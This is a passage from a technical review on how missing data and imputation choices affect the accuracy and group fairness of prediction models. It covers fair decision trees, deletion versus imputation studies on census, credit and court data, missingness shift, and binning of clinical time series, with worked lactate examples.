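3. Choose the division with the lowest total loss, as long as it improves on the undivided cluster and both parts are large enough and contain a minimum share of each group.
4. Repeat until no allowed division helps, then train a fair classifier in each cluster.

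They tested this on 2,400 artificial records in which a low value of one input predicted the outcome when a second input was present, and a high value predicted it when the second input was missing. The second input was missing for 43% of one group and 20% of the other. Clustering gave nearly perfect accuracy with very little disparity between the groups. Indicators did much worse because they cannot reverse the sign of the first input's weight. But in survey data on US high-school students, the algorithm found few useful divisions. It produced an average of 2.5 clusters when the minimum cluster size was 500, and 1.3 when it was 4,000.

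### Trees that route missing values

A decision tree sorts records through a series of splits, such as lactate above or below 2, and gives everyone who ends up in the same place the same prediction. With a method called missing incorporated in attributes (MIA), the training algorithm also decides where to send missing values at each split. It compares three options:

- Missing values go with the low values.
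- Missing values go with the high values.
- Missing values go one way and all recorded values go the other.

It chooses the option that reduces error most. In the lactate example, the last option separates Patient 2 from Patient 1 without filling in a missing value. The review *Missing Data in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (2025) cites a comparison on four healthcare datasets in which boosted trees, which combine many small trees, predicted best when they used MIA.

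### Fair trees without imputation

*Fairness without Imputation* (Jeong, Wang and Calmon, 2021) is an early paper that combines this method with a fairness constraint. It motivates the combination with three theorems about what can go wrong when an analyst imputes before training.

One theorem concerns the best single fill value when gaps are random within each group. The difference between the groups' reconstruction errors is

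$$\left|(p_B - p_A)(\mu_B - \mu_A)^2 + \sigma_A^2 - \sigma_B^2\right|,$$

where $p$ is a group's share of all missing values, $\mu$ its mean and $\sigma^2$ its variance. If group B has 80% of the gaps, the means differ by 2 and the variances are equal, the difference is 0.6 × 4, or 2.4. Group A has the larger error, because the best fill is close to the mean of the group with more gaps. In practice, an analyst can average only the recorded values. If most of these come from group A, group B has the larger error instead.

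Another theorem gives an upper limit on how much the group error gap can grow if the fill used in testing differs from the one used in training. The proof includes an example that reaches this limit. The input that the model uses is missing for everyone, and filling it with 0 produces no errors. If the test-time fill is instead 1 for one group, that group's error rate rises from 0 to 100%, while the other group's stays at 0.

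The remaining theorem states that no imputation method allows a fair and accurate model in every class of models. This is weaker than it sounds, because the proof uses a class in which every imputation method would fail.

Jeong and colleagues' method, Fair MIP Forest, minimises classification error plus a penalty proportional to the group error gap. It uses mixed-integer programming, an optimisation technique that can choose all the splits in a tree and where missing values go at the same time. To save time, they stopped training each tree after 60 seconds, and they took a majority vote among about 30 trees.

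They compared it with an ordinary decision tree and three existing fairness algorithms. Each used either mean imputation or nearest-neighbour imputation, which fills gaps with values from similar records. The table summarises the results over 10 random divisions of the data. The fairness measure was the false negative gap, except for incomes, where it was the false positive gap.

| Data and outcome | Gaps | Fair MIP Forest's result |
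|---|---|---|
| COMPAS: reoffending, 4,206 defendants | Prior offences erased for 40% of Black and 10% of white defendants, and sex for 60% and 20% | More accurate than every alternative at the same gap |
| Adult: high income, 7,834 people | Marital status erased for 40% of men and weekly hours for 30%, neither for women | Level with the best alternative |
| HSLS: top half in mathematics, over 23,000 students surveyed | Real gaps in the survey | More accurate at wider gaps, but one alternative reached a smaller gap, near 1 point |

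Jeong and colleagues chose the erasure rates in COMPAS and Adult so that the ordinary tree would show a clear disparity. They also changed both the fairness algorithm and the handling of missing values, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from avoiding imputation.

### Adding missingness to existing fairness methods

Two years later, Feng and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison, keeping existing fairness algorithms and changing only how the data represented missing values. They used COMPAS, two versions of the income data and HSLS, and compared their methods with imputation alone. They created MCAR, MAR and MNAR versions of COMPAS and the income data.

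With logistic regression, Feng and colleagues' methods performed about as well as imputation alone when data were MCAR or MAR. When data were MNAR, missingness indicators and affinely adaptive classification combined accuracy and fairness clearly better, mainly because they were more accurate. The MNAR test favoured these methods because the researchers made missingness depend directly on the outcome. In COMPAS, for example, the number of prior offences was missing for 40% of people who reoffended and 10% of those who didn't.

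The results on HSLS, where the missing values were real, were more mixed. With one fairness algorithm, indicators were only marginally better than imputation alone, and affinely adaptive classification was the most accurate but had a wider gap between groups. With another, all three methods beat imputation alone. Indicators also improved the trade-off between accuracy and the group gap with three of four further algorithms.

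Feng and colleagues proposed FairMissBag for nonlinear models. It resamples the training data within each combination of group and outcome, adds indicators for missing values, and imputes each sample. It then trains a fair classifier on each sample and either picks one classifier at random or averages their scores. On HSLS, it improved both accuracy and fairness for some pairings of imputation method and fairness algorithm. For others, it achieved higher accuracy only with a wider gap between groups. Like Jeong and colleagues, Feng and colleagues report trade-off curves rather than a single figure for the gain.

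### Work since 2025

More recent research has moved towards models that seldom need a missing value. *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values* (Stempfle, Matsson et al., 2025) adds a penalty during training whenever a prediction depends on a missing input. In one example, an ordinary decision tree for diagnosing cognitive impairment begins with a brain scan, which 77% of patients lack, and has an AUC of 0.74. The penalised tree begins with a cognitive test and uses the scan only for patients with low scores, all of whom had one. Its AUC is 0.73, and none of its predictions depend on a missing value.

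The table compares their boosted trees with XGBoost, a widely used version without the penalty. Reliance is the share of people whose prediction uses at least one missing input.

| Outcome | AUC, XGBoost | AUC, penalised | Reliance, XGBoost | Reliance, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in dementia diagnosis | 0.790 | 0.785 | 60.9% | 1.6% |
| Credit risk | 0.784 | 0.756 | 69.3% | 5.9% |
| Life expectancy | 0.982 | 0.959 | 56.1% | 16.5% |
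| High blood pressure | 0.848 | 0.832 | 95.7% | 0.3% |

AUC falls only slightly, partly because Stempfle and colleagues chose the model that relied least on missing values among those that reached at least 95% of the best AUC. The method works best when other inputs predict which values are present. If gaps are completely random, a model can avoid them only by using the incomplete inputs less. Stempfle and colleagues did not compare error rates between groups.

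*Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) rewrites a tree so that it makes a prediction only when every possible fill would lead to the same one. Suppose a tree flags anyone who is over 80 or has a lactate above 2. The tree flags an 85-year-old without a lactate test, whatever the missing value is. Such predictions always match those from complete data, even if the missing values are MNAR. A 60-year-old without the test gets no prediction, so a group with more missing values may receive fewer predictions.

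Language models can also be told in words that a test is missing. Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi (2025), in *Mind the data gap*, gave ten models lists of patients' laboratory results and asked them to predict death, a long hospital stay or readmission. They either left missing tests off the list or marked them as not measured, and in some runs told the models to consider why the tests were missing. Indicators of missing tests improved a logistic regression on the same patients but affected the language models inconsistently. With the added instructions, the calibration error of one model, Qwen 3 14B, rose by more than 50%. Larger models tended to benefit more, although that trend was not statistically significant, and newer models may behave differently.

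### Indicators as proxies for group membership

The main fairness objection to indicators is that they can reveal a person's group. In the HSLS data, Jeong and colleagues found that the education of a student's second caregiver was missing for 51.0% of Black, Hispanic, Native American and Pacific Islander students and 35.8% of white and Asian students. If the two groups were the same size, a missing answer would raise the probability that a student belonged to the first group from 50% to 59%. If the student left three unrelated questions unanswered, each with these same missing rates, the probability would rise to 74%.

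Removing the indicators may not remove this information, because a flexible model may recognise the filled values and other inputs may reveal the group. An analyst can instead keep the indicators and constrain the group error gap directly, as Feng and colleagues did. In the lactate example, removing the record of who went untested would cause the hospital to miss 16 deaths it could have predicted.

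Indicators also do not solve the earlier problem, where a test is missing in group A because patients look well and in group B because patients cannot get it. A model with an indicator but no group label still underestimates the risk for untested members of group B.

Teeple (2023), in *Missingness and Equity of Clinical Model Predictive Performance*, provides the most direct evidence of harm. The study compared ways of handling missing laboratory results, including indicators, multiple imputation and pattern sub-models, in a model that predicts death to guide palliative care. No method removed the existing disparity between Black and white patients, and indicators produced the largest disparity. Using indicators would have directed more palliative care to white patients. The data came from a single site, so the result may not apply elsewhere.

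### Hidden data and changing habits

Indicators can also give people a reason to withhold information. If a lender's model treats a missing income as better than a low one, applicants with low incomes benefit from leaving the field blank. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this risk. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (2020) proposes three classifiers that remove the incentive, including a modified logistic regression. The risk is greatest where people supply their own data and want a particular decision, as in lending or admissions.

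A change in recording habits can do more damage, because it can affect everyone at once. Suppose that a software fault deletes the normal lactate results of 100 of the 300 tested patients, 4 of whom die. Of the 200 patients now without a result, 20 die, a risk of 10%. A model with an indicator still predicts 16% for these patients, while a model without one still predicts 7% for all 400 patients. The 7% remains correct on average because the deleted values happened to equal the fill value. If the fault affects a clinic that mainly serves one group, that group will get most of the new false alarms.

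*Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (2022) shows that indicators can also help analysts adjust to such changes. It treats a change in missingness as covariate shift only when indicators are available. Under covariate shift, the mix of records changes but the risk for a given record and missingness pattern stays the same. The software fault violates this condition even with indicators, because it lowers the risk among patients without a result from 16% to 10%.

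### When to use indicators

The case for indicators is strongest when missingness helps predict the outcome and staff will record data the same way after deployment. *The Missing Indicator Method* (Van Ness, Halpin-Gregorio and colleagues, 2022) found that indicators improve predictions when gaps are informative. It also proved that uninformative indicators do no harm to linear models with unlimited data. With limited data and many inputs, however, they can cause overfitting, where the model fits chance patterns in the training set. The paper therefore recommends adding indicators only for inputs whose gaps are informative.

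Indicators can help even when gaps are completely random, because they mark which values are guesses. *Imputation for prediction* (2024) tested this by shuffling the indicators within each record, which preserved the number of gaps but not their location. The correct indicators improved predictions, while the shuffled ones made them worse for every model except XGBoost, where they had no effect. However, *Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data* notes that recent work found minimal benefit from indicators with data from a single point in time.

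The case for missingness indicators is weakest when the deployed system will require complete inputs. *Imputation and Missing Indicators for handling missing data* (2022), a simulation study of clinical prediction models, found that indicators can harm performance in this setting if missingness in the training data depended on the outcome. It recommends multiple imputation that includes the outcome instead. If values will still be missing after deployment, indicators are worth testing. Teeple's result is a reason to compare each group's error rates with and without them before adopting them for their higher overall accuracy.

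## What comparisons of imputation methods on tabular data find

Most of the experiments described so far compared a few methods on one or two datasets. Larger studies have tested many methods on public census, credit and court records, and their findings differ on which method is fairest. They differ most on complete-case analysis, usually called deletion in this literature.

### Deletion against imputation

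In *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques*, Aeysha Bhatti, Trudie Sandrock and Johané Nienkemper-Swanepoel found that deleting incomplete training records was the fairest method on average. They took complete records from German credit (1,000 applicants), Adult (45,222 people) and COMPAS (7,214 defendants), and erased values at a rate of 50% from one or two inputs that were strongly related to the outcome. Depending on the run, the missing values were MCAR, MAR (more common in the disadvantaged group) or MNAR. They then deleted the incomplete training records or filled in the missing values by mode, regression or nearest-neighbour imputation, and trained four types of model.

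Bhatti and colleagues measured gaps between groups in selection rate, false negative rate and false positive rate. With two sensitive attributes per dataset, they made 18 comparisons, and the method of handling missing values made a statistically significant difference in 13 of them. Deletion most often had the smallest average gap, and mode or nearest-neighbour imputation the largest. Deletion reduced accuracy only slightly. They report p-values and box plots rather than average gaps, so it is hard to tell how large deletion's advantage was.

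In *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*, Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues studied values that were already missing from four income and credit datasets. In four of six comparisons by sex, race or age, incomplete records were more common in the disadvantaged group. The researchers compared pipelines that filled the gaps in both the training and test sets with a baseline that deleted incomplete training records. The baseline still filled the gaps in the test set, since a deployed system has to score everyone. The table counts 216 combinations of dataset, group, fairness measure, model and fill method, each based on 100 trained models.

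| Effect of filling instead of deleting | Less accurate | No significant change in accuracy | More accurate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less fair | 4 | 23 | 24 | 51 (24%) |
| No significant change in fairness | 21 | 55 | 52 | 128 (59%) |
| Fairer | 3 | 4 | 30 | 37 (17%) |

Filling in missing values made no clear difference to fairness in most combinations, but it worsened fairness somewhat more often than it improved it. The direction of the effect depended on the fairness measure. Guha and colleagues also tested repairs to outliers and wrong labels. Across all types of cleaning, the gap in sensitivity worsened in 33% of combinations and improved in 8%. The gap in precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, worsened in 11% and improved in 17%. These percentages don't show how large the changes were. The 100 models in each combination also come from only 20 random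 divisions of the data, so the results are probably less independent than the significance tests assume.

In *Still More Shades of Null*, Arif Khan, Herasymuk and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite conclusion about deletion and advise readers, "Do not drop your nulls!" (missing values). Their evaluation suite, Shades-of-Null, covers 29,736 pipelines that combine 15 ways of handling missing values, seven datasets and six types of model. The datasets range from a diabetes survey of 952 people to employment data on 302,640. In the main experiments, they made 30% of the records incomplete in both the training and test sets, in patterns meant to resemble real behaviour. In the diabetes data, for example, the MAR pattern hid family history of diabetes for 20% of women and 10% of men, while the MNAR pattern hid it for 25% of people with such a history and 5% of those without.

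Deletion clearly reduced accuracy. In the diabetes data, it lowered the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and precision on a scale from 0 to 1, by up to 0.1. The evidence that it reduced fairness is much weaker. Arif Khan and colleagues mainly report the difference in sensitivity between groups, which is the false negative gap with its sign reversed. Across all pipelines, the rank correlation between deletion and a small gap ranged from −0.02 to 0.03, depending on the missingness mechanism, where 0 means no relationship.

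Pooled figures like these can hide opposite effects in different datasets. In the bank-marketing data, deletion narrowed the gap under MAR and MNAR. An earlier, 2024 version of the paper reported that deletion could widen the gap in the law-school data and could either narrow or widen it in the diabetes data.

Most imputation methods produced a gap between groups close to that of a model trained on complete data, whether that gap was about 1 percentage point, as for heart disease, or about 20, as for bank marketing. The main exception was BoostClean, which combines data cleaning with model training. In the income data, it reduced a gap of 10 points to almost none, but its F1 score was 0.08 lower than that of other methods. In the law-school data, it widened the gap from 8 points to 10.

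This general stability contrasts with results on MIMIC III, where Jeanselme and colleagues reversed the gap by changing the imputation method. One likely reason is that their pipeline filled in more values, about 26 of 67 inputs for the average patient, while 70% of the records in the main Shades-of-Null experiments had no missing values.

### How the designs differ

*Impact of Imputation Strategies on Fairness in Machine Learning* (Caton, Malisetty and Haas, 2022) compared nine imputation methods but did not test deletion. The table lists the four designs.

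| Study | Missing values | Test records | Deletion tested | Constant fill tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhatti and colleagues | Erased at a rate of 50% | Complete | Yes | No |
| Guha and colleagues | Already missing | Filled | As the baseline | For categories |
| Arif Khan and colleagues | Erased from 30% of records | Made incomplete | Yes | For categories |
| Caton and colleagues | Erased at random, 1% to 10% of a column | Apparently filled | No | No |

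Bhatti and colleagues tested every model on the original, complete records, so they measured complete-data error. This kind of test favors deletion, because a model trained after deletion has seen only real values, like those in the test set. A model trained after mode imputation has fitted its weights partly to filled values, which never appear in the test. When the test records are also filled, as in the study by Guha and colleagues, the test measures pipeline error, and a model trained on filled values gets the kind of input it was trained on.

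A bank can delete incomplete records from its training data, but it still has to make decisions about applicants whose forms are incomplete. If an auditor deletes those applicants from the test set, the audit leaves out the model's errors on them. In the earlier laboratory example, deleting incomplete records from the test set hid a 27-point false negative gap.

Dataset size also matters. Adult has about 30,000 training records, so Bhatti and colleagues still had about 15,000 after deleting half, which is plenty for 13 inputs. In the much smaller German dataset, the fairer methods tended to be less accurate.

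To measure stability in Shades-of-Null, Arif Khan and colleagues trained 50 versions of each model on different random samples and counted how often the versions agreed about each person. If 45 versions flag someone and 5 do not, the stability score is (45 − 5)/50, or 0.8. Deletion lowered stability under every missingness mechanism in the diabetes survey, whose training set had only 633 people before any were deleted. In large datasets, even simple fills preserved stability.

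The effect of deleting incomplete records depends on whose records have gaps. Suppose group B makes up 20% of a training set, and values are missing for 40% of group B and 10% of group A. Deletion reduces group B's share to 14%. If the gaps depend only on group membership, the remaining members of group B are still typical of their group. But if people withhold information that would count against them, deletion removes many of the least favourable records from the disadvantaged group. A model trained on the rest may then give that group more favourable predictions. Arif Khan and colleagues explain the smaller gap in the bank-marketing data this way.

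Bhatti and colleagues conclude that the missingness mechanism does not significantly affect fairness, but its effect had a p-value below 0.05 in 4 of their 18 comparisons, including two of 0.0001 or less for differences between men and women in the Adult dataset. In three of the four, the effect of the mechanism also depended on the imputation method. The results therefore don't justify ignoring why values are missing.

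### Whether incomplete records are "fairer"

An earlier argument against deleting incomplete records rests on differences in the data before any model is trained. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues split the Adult, COMPAS and Titanic datasets into records with and without missing values. In each part, they compared how often two groups had the favourable outcome, which was an income above $50,000 in Adult, no reoffending in COMPAS and survival in Titanic. The table shows the differences between the groups in percentage points.

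| Data and groups compared | All records | Records with gaps | Complete records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, white minus other | 10.1 | 3.6 | 10.4 |
| Adult, men minus women | 19.5 | 11.2 | 19.9 |
| COMPAS, white minus other | 8.6 | 7.2 | 9.2 |
| COMPAS, women minus men | 11.6 | 2.4 | 11.9 |
| Titanic, first class minus other | 31.5 | 27.2 | 31.2 |
| Titanic, women minus men | 53.7 | 47.3 | 54.6 |

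The difference was smaller among incomplete records in all six comparisons, and Martínez-Plumed and colleagues wrote that these records "seem to be fairer than the rest". Arif Khan and colleagues quote this sentence and object that fairness is a property of a model and its decisions, not of rows in a table. They reinterpret the finding as evidence that leaving out incomplete records can make a model less fair.

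Bhatti and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that people with missing values may have lower rates of the favourable outcome in both groups. Suppose that 30% of men and 20% of women with complete records have high incomes, compared with 12% of men and 8% of women with missing values. The difference between men and women falls from 10 percentage points to 4, although men are 1.5 times as likely to have a high income in both cases.

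The table is also weak evidence for the claim that deletion makes models less fair. Deleting the incomplete records changes the overall difference by less than one point in every comparison. For passenger class on the Titanic, deletion narrows the difference slightly, even though the difference was smaller among the deleted records than among the rest. This can happen because the overall figure also depends on how many people in each class have missing values.

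Some of the subgroups are also small. Only 314 COMPAS records had missing values. If about a fifth of those defendants were women, as in the full dataset, the 2.4-point difference has a standard error of about 7 points.

A model trained on the records may not show the same patterns as the records. According to Bhatti and colleagues, a later version of the same research found that imputation led to more accurate but less fair models than deletion. Caton and colleagues, however, cite the research as support for imputation over deletion.

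### Mode imputation and the choice of model

Caton and colleagues used the same three datasets as the Stellenbosch team but reached different conclusions about mode imputation and about models. They picked columns at random, erased 1%, 5% or 10% of the values in each, and repeated every scenario 100 times, for 208,800 results. They trained logistic regressions, random forests and linear support vector classifiers (which separate two classes with a straight boundary), and evaluated them with four measures of group fairness and one of inequality between individuals.

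The imputation method and the type of model each had a statistically significant effect on every measure, and the effect of one depended on the other. With so many results, though, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. The percentage of missing values made little difference to most measures. Even a low percentage could affect many people, since erasing 10% of the values in each of ten columns leaves about 35% of records complete.

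Caton and colleagues ranked combinations on each measure and averaged the ranks, with possible averages from 1 (best) to 33 (worst). Mode imputation had average fairness ranks of 2.5 to 4.1, depending on the model, while methods for numerical columns had ranks of 5.9 to 18.8. But the researchers used mode imputation only for categorical columns, which were fewer, so it altered less of the data.

Bhatti and colleagues, who found mode imputation among the least fair methods, used it for numerical inputs too. In the Adult dataset, only capital gains had missing values. Most people have no capital gains, so mode imputation fills in 0. This has the same effect as under-reporting, which makes a model rely more on correlated inputs. These might include marital status and working hours, which differ between men and women. This could explain the wider gaps between groups, but nobody has tested it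 on these models.

The two teams also disagree about random forests. In the Stellenbosch experiments, random forests were the fairest models on average and logistic regression the least fair. For numerical fills, Caton and colleagues ranked random forests least fair and support vector classifiers fairest. But those support vector classifiers predicted poorly, with average performance ranks of about 15 to 17, compared with 8 to 10 for random forests, and some runs went badly wrong. A good fairness rank may partly reflect poor prediction, because a model that gives nearly everyone the same prediction has almost no group error gap.

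Guha and colleagues found that data cleaning reduced fairness least often for logistic regression, in 20% of combinations, compared with 25% for a nearest-neighbour model. This is consistent with the Stellenbosch result because Guha and colleagues measured how much each model's gap changed after cleaning, and a model can have a wide gap that hardly changes.

### Constant fills

Two of the four studies tested a constant fill, but only for categorical inputs. They filled every gap with the same "dummy" category, so a missing occupation is treated as a separate occupation. If the model receives a yes-or-no column for each category, as in Shades-of-Null, the dummy category's column is a missingness indicator.

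Guha and colleagues found 37 combinations in which filling in missing values improved fairness compared with deletion. Of these, 22 used a dummy category and 15 used the most common category. They suggest that the dummy category helps because it lets the model treat people with missing values separately. In the US census data, for example, occupation is missing for people under 18 because the question does not apply to them, so a separate category describes them correctly and filling in the most common occupation would be wrong.

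One weakness of the comparison is that the baseline also used a dummy category in its test set, so switching to the most common category changed the fill in both training and testing. The tally also covers only improvements, so it doesn't show how often each fill made fairness worse.

Arif Khan and colleagues filled in missing categorical values with a dummy value and missing numerical values with the median. This was often as accurate as more elaborate methods, and much faster. On the employment data, it took 0.8 seconds, while the slowest method, an automated search over neural networks, took 29 hours.

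Arif Khan and colleagues found that filling missing values with a dummy category had no general benefit for fairness. The rank correlation between using this fill and having a small error gap between groups was between −0.06 and −0.01. The dummy category may have done better in the earlier study because the values were missing for different reasons. Khan and colleagues erased real answers, so their dummy category mixed people whose true answers differed, whereas some of the naturally missing values in the census data shared a single meaning.

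None of the four studies deliberately tested filling in missing numerical values with 0, so they provide almost no direct evidence about zero-filling blood pressure or other measurements for which 0 is an extreme value.

### Equal reconstruction error and unequal predictions

Zhang and Long tested seven imputation methods on COMPAS for what they call imputation unfairness, a difference in imputation accuracy between groups. The unfairness grew with the overall share of missing values, the difference in that share between groups, and the imbalance in group sizes.

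An imputation method can have the same reconstruction error in two groups but lead to different prediction errors. Suppose a rule flags patients with a laboratory value of at least 2, and every untested patient who needs care has a true value of 2.5. If the method fills in 3.5 for these patients in group A and 1.5 for those in group B, the squared error is 1 in both groups, but the rule flags all of them in group A and none in group B. A method can also be much less accurate for one group with little effect on that group's predictions, if the imputed input has little weight in the model.

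Arif Khan and colleagues found both patterns. They measured imputation quality partly by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the filled values have the same distribution as the true ones and grows as the distributions become more different. In the German data with mixed mechanisms, the difference in divergence between groups ranged from about −1.5 to 1.5 across five methods, but all five led to a sensitivity gap of about 2 points. In the diabetes data under MAR, four methods produced almost no difference in divergence between groups, but their sensitivity gaps ranged from 4 to 12 points.

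In the diabetes data, filling missing values with a dummy category almost never matched the true value, while the best imputation methods nearly always did. Models trained on the resulting datasets still had similar overall F1 scores. An auditor therefore has to measure the group error gap directly from the model's predictions.

### When missingness changes after training

The pattern of missing values can also change between training and use. In the earlier laboratory example, zero-filling produced a false negative gap of 27 points when 40% of group B and 10% of group A had no test. With the same rule and fill, the gap falls to 9 points if staff later test more of group B, so that only 20% go untested, and rises to 45 points if 60% go untested.

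Arif Khan and colleagues call such a change missingness shift. They trained models under one mechanism and tested them under another, and varied the share of missing values in the training and test sets. Most of the detailed results they published are for a random forest trained on the diabetes data. When the share of missing values in training rose to 50%, the F1 score fell by about 10% with deletion and about 5% with most other methods.

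The sensitivity gap showed no consistent trend. The imputation method missForest predicts missing values with random forests. When training values were missing completely at random (MCAR), it kept the gap close to that of a model trained on complete data only if the training and test sets had the same share of missing values. When training values were missing at random (MAR), it did so only if the shares differed.

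As the share of missing values in the test set rose, the gap generally widened with three methods, including BoostClean, and stayed about the same with three others, including missForest. With deletion, the gap widened when values were MCAR or MNAR in both the training and test sets but narrowed when they were MAR in both. Arif Khan and colleagues worry that a method that performs best in development may not preserve fairness after deployment.

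Some of this inconsistency could be chance, because the test set has only about 300 people. Even if half of them had diabetes and half of those were women, each group's sensitivity would be calculated from about 75 people. With a sensitivity near 90%, the gap would have a standard error of about 5 points, while the plotted gaps range from roughly 5 to 20 points. Using the same people in several scenarios would cancel only part of this noise.

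All of these shifts are artificial. Arif Khan and colleagues knew of no dataset that documents a naturally occurring change in missingness, so their experiments cannot show how large such changes usually are.

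## Filling gaps in time series

The studies of tabular data gave each person a single row, with one value per input. A hospital record is a series of readings at uneven times, so a patient may have a lactate result at 3 a.m. and no other for nine hours. Analysts usually divide time into equal intervals, called bins, and put the readings in a grid with one row per bin and one column per variable. This step creates most of the gaps they then have to fill.

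### How bin width creates gaps

Lipton, Kale and Wetzel (2016), in *Modeling Missing Data in Clinical Time Series with RNNs*, divided 10,401 stays in a children's intensive care unit into hourly bins, averaging readings from the same hour. Staff recorded vital signs about once an hour but ran blood tests such as glucose about once a day. A daily test leaves 23 of every 24 hourly bins empty, even if staff never miss a test. In the intensive-care data used for *Missingness as Signal* (2026), the share of missing values ranged from 3.6% for heart rate to 89.7% for blood pH.

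Wider bins have fewer gaps. In *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data*, Digitale, Franzon and colleagues used four-hour bins for children on ventilators. Only 18.2% of all cells were empty, although white blood cell counts were still missing from 77% of bins. *Informative Missingness to Generate Irregular Clinical Time Series* (2026) also uses four-hour bins to limit artificial gaps. But binning blurs the exact time of each reading and forces the analyst to merge readings that share a bin, as *Temporal Dynamic Embedding for Irregularly Sampled Time Series* (2025) notes.

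Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Patient Trajectories from the Electronic Health Records with Action-Conditioned World Models*, compared four time-bin widths using the same model and data. The AUC for predicting admission to intensive care was 0.882 with 3-hour bins, 0.891 with 6-hour, 0.884 with 9-hour and 0.876 with 12-hour. Six-hour bins were also best for predicting sepsis and long stays. These effects of bin width are small, and they don't measure differences between groups.

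Bin width can have a much larger effect on the difference in missing values between groups. Suppose staff test group A every four hours and group B every eight.

| Bin width | Missing, A | Missing, B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 75% | 87.5% | +12.5 points |
| 2 hours | 50% | 75% | +25 points |
| 4 hours | 0% | 50% | +50 points |
| 8 hours | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The patients and tests are the same in every row. With eight-hour bins, an auditor would find no missing values in either group, although group A still has twice as many results. Jeanselme and colleagues in effect used a single 24-hour bin, so differences in test orders hardly showed up as missing values.

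The same thing can happen with real vital signs. Shi and colleagues counted each hour without a temperature reading as missing, and found adjusted missingness rates of 62.1% for white patients and 65.9% for Black patients. White patients had an average of 11.7 readings a day and Black patients had 9.7, so if staff had spaced the readings evenly, four-hour bins would have had no gaps in either group.

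### One patient's lactate over six hours

The patient below has lactate results in hours 1, 2 and 6. The true values for the other hours are known only because the patient is invented.

| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | Hour 5 | Hour 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True lactate | 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Recorded lactate | 3 | 4 | – | – | – | 6 |
| Zero-filling | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
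| Last value carried forward | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Linear interpolation | 3 | 4 | 4.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 6 |
| Mask (1 = missing) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hours since last result | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Linear interpolation fills a gap with values on a straight line between the results on either side. A mask is a missingness indicator for every cell of the grid, with 1 marking a missing value. Some papers use 1 for a recorded value instead, so anyone combining code from two projects has to check which convention each uses.

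The next table shows how each fill changes the series. The trend is the slope of the best-fitting straight line, and the variance is the average squared distance from the mean.

| Series | Mean | Trend per hour | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 5.0 | +0.74 | 2.0 |
| Zero-filling | 2.2 | +0.09 | 5.5 |
| Zero-filling after standardising | 3.2 | +0.26 | 2.1 |
| Last value carried forward | 4.2 | +0.43 | 0.8 |
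| Linear interpolation | 4.7 | +0.57 | 1.0 |
| Recorded values only | 4.3 | +0.57 | 1.6 |

Zero-filling more than halves the mean, almost removes the upward trend and nearly triples the variance. It also makes the patient appear to recover completely in hour 3 and relapse in hour 6. Zero-filling after standardising fills the gaps with the population average, which is 2 in this example. The variance is then close to its true value, but only by coincidence. Carrying the last value forward and interpolating both make the series too smooth and miss the peak of 7.

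A mask leaves the filled values unchanged, but a sufficiently flexible model can use it to discount the zeros and rely on the three recorded results, as in the last row. With the time since the last result, the model can also give more weight to a value from one hour ago than to one from three hours ago.

Some models build this loss of trust into the fill itself. *Temporal Dynamic Embedding* describes a recurrent network (a network that reads a series step by step and keeps a memory of earlier steps) in which the last value decays towards the variable's mean. If $\delta$ is the time since the last result and $\mu$ is the mean, the fill is

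$$\hat{x} = \gamma(\delta)\,x_{last} + \bigl(1-\gamma(\delta)\bigr)\,\mu,$$

where $\gamma$ falls from 1 towards 0 as $\delta$ grows. If $\gamma$ halves every two hours, this patient's fills for hours 3 to 5 are 3.4, 3.0 and 2.7, while the true lactate rises to 7. A sick patient who goes longer without a test therefore looks more and more average.

One dataset can combine several of these methods. *Dynamic Mortality Risk Predictions in Pediatric Critical Care Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) set missing drug entries to 0, meaning the child did not receive the drug, and carried vital signs and laboratory values forward until the next reading. If a child never had a measurement, its value was 0 throughout the stay, which after standardising meant the population average. These averages were not adjusted for age. Normal blood pressure is lower in babies than in teenagers, so the average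 would be too high for a baby and too low for a teenager. Lipton and colleagues corrected blood pressure, heart rate and breathing rate for age before filling any gaps.

### Interpolation uses results from the future

At hour 4, the hospital doesn't yet have the result from hour 6, so a live system cannot interpolate between hours 2 and 6. It can carry the hour 2 result forward, fill in a constant or forecast a value from earlier results.

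Suppose the system raises an alarm when lactate reaches 5. The alarm goes off at hour 4 in an audit on interpolated records, but at hour 6 in the hospital, where the last value is carried forward. The audit therefore counts the warning as two hours earlier than the system could have given it.

Data preparation software can prevent this error. *Benchmark time series data sets for PyTorch* (2022) describes torchtime, a package whose mean and carry-forward options never use later readings from the same series. Gaps before the first reading have no earlier value to carry forward, so torchtime fills them with the mean of the training data.

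### Older values in the group with fewer tests

In the bin-width example, the value carried forward in an hourly grid is on average 1.5 hours old in group A and 3.5 hours old in group B. To see how this becomes a group error gap, suppose a patient's lactate rises from 1 to 5, stays there for 12 hours and returns to 1. The rise is equally likely to begin at any point between two tests. A rule flags every hour in which the filled series is at least 2.

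| Fill | High hours missed, A | High hours missed, B | B minus A | False-alarm hours, A | False-alarm hours, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 75% | 87.5% | +12.5 points | 0 | 0 |
| Last value carried forward | 12.5% | 29.2% | +16.7 points | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Linear interpolation | 0% | 2.1% | +2.1 points | 3 | 5.3 |

With zero-filling, the rule can flag a patient only in an hour with a test. Carrying the last value forward works far better for both groups but widens the gap between them. Patients in group B wait longer for their first high result, and their old high values stay in the record longer after they recover, so they have more missed hours and more false alarms. Interpolation nearly removes the gap in missed hours, but no hospital could do this in live use. An auditor who interpolated the test records would report a 2-point gap for a system whose actual gap is 17 points.

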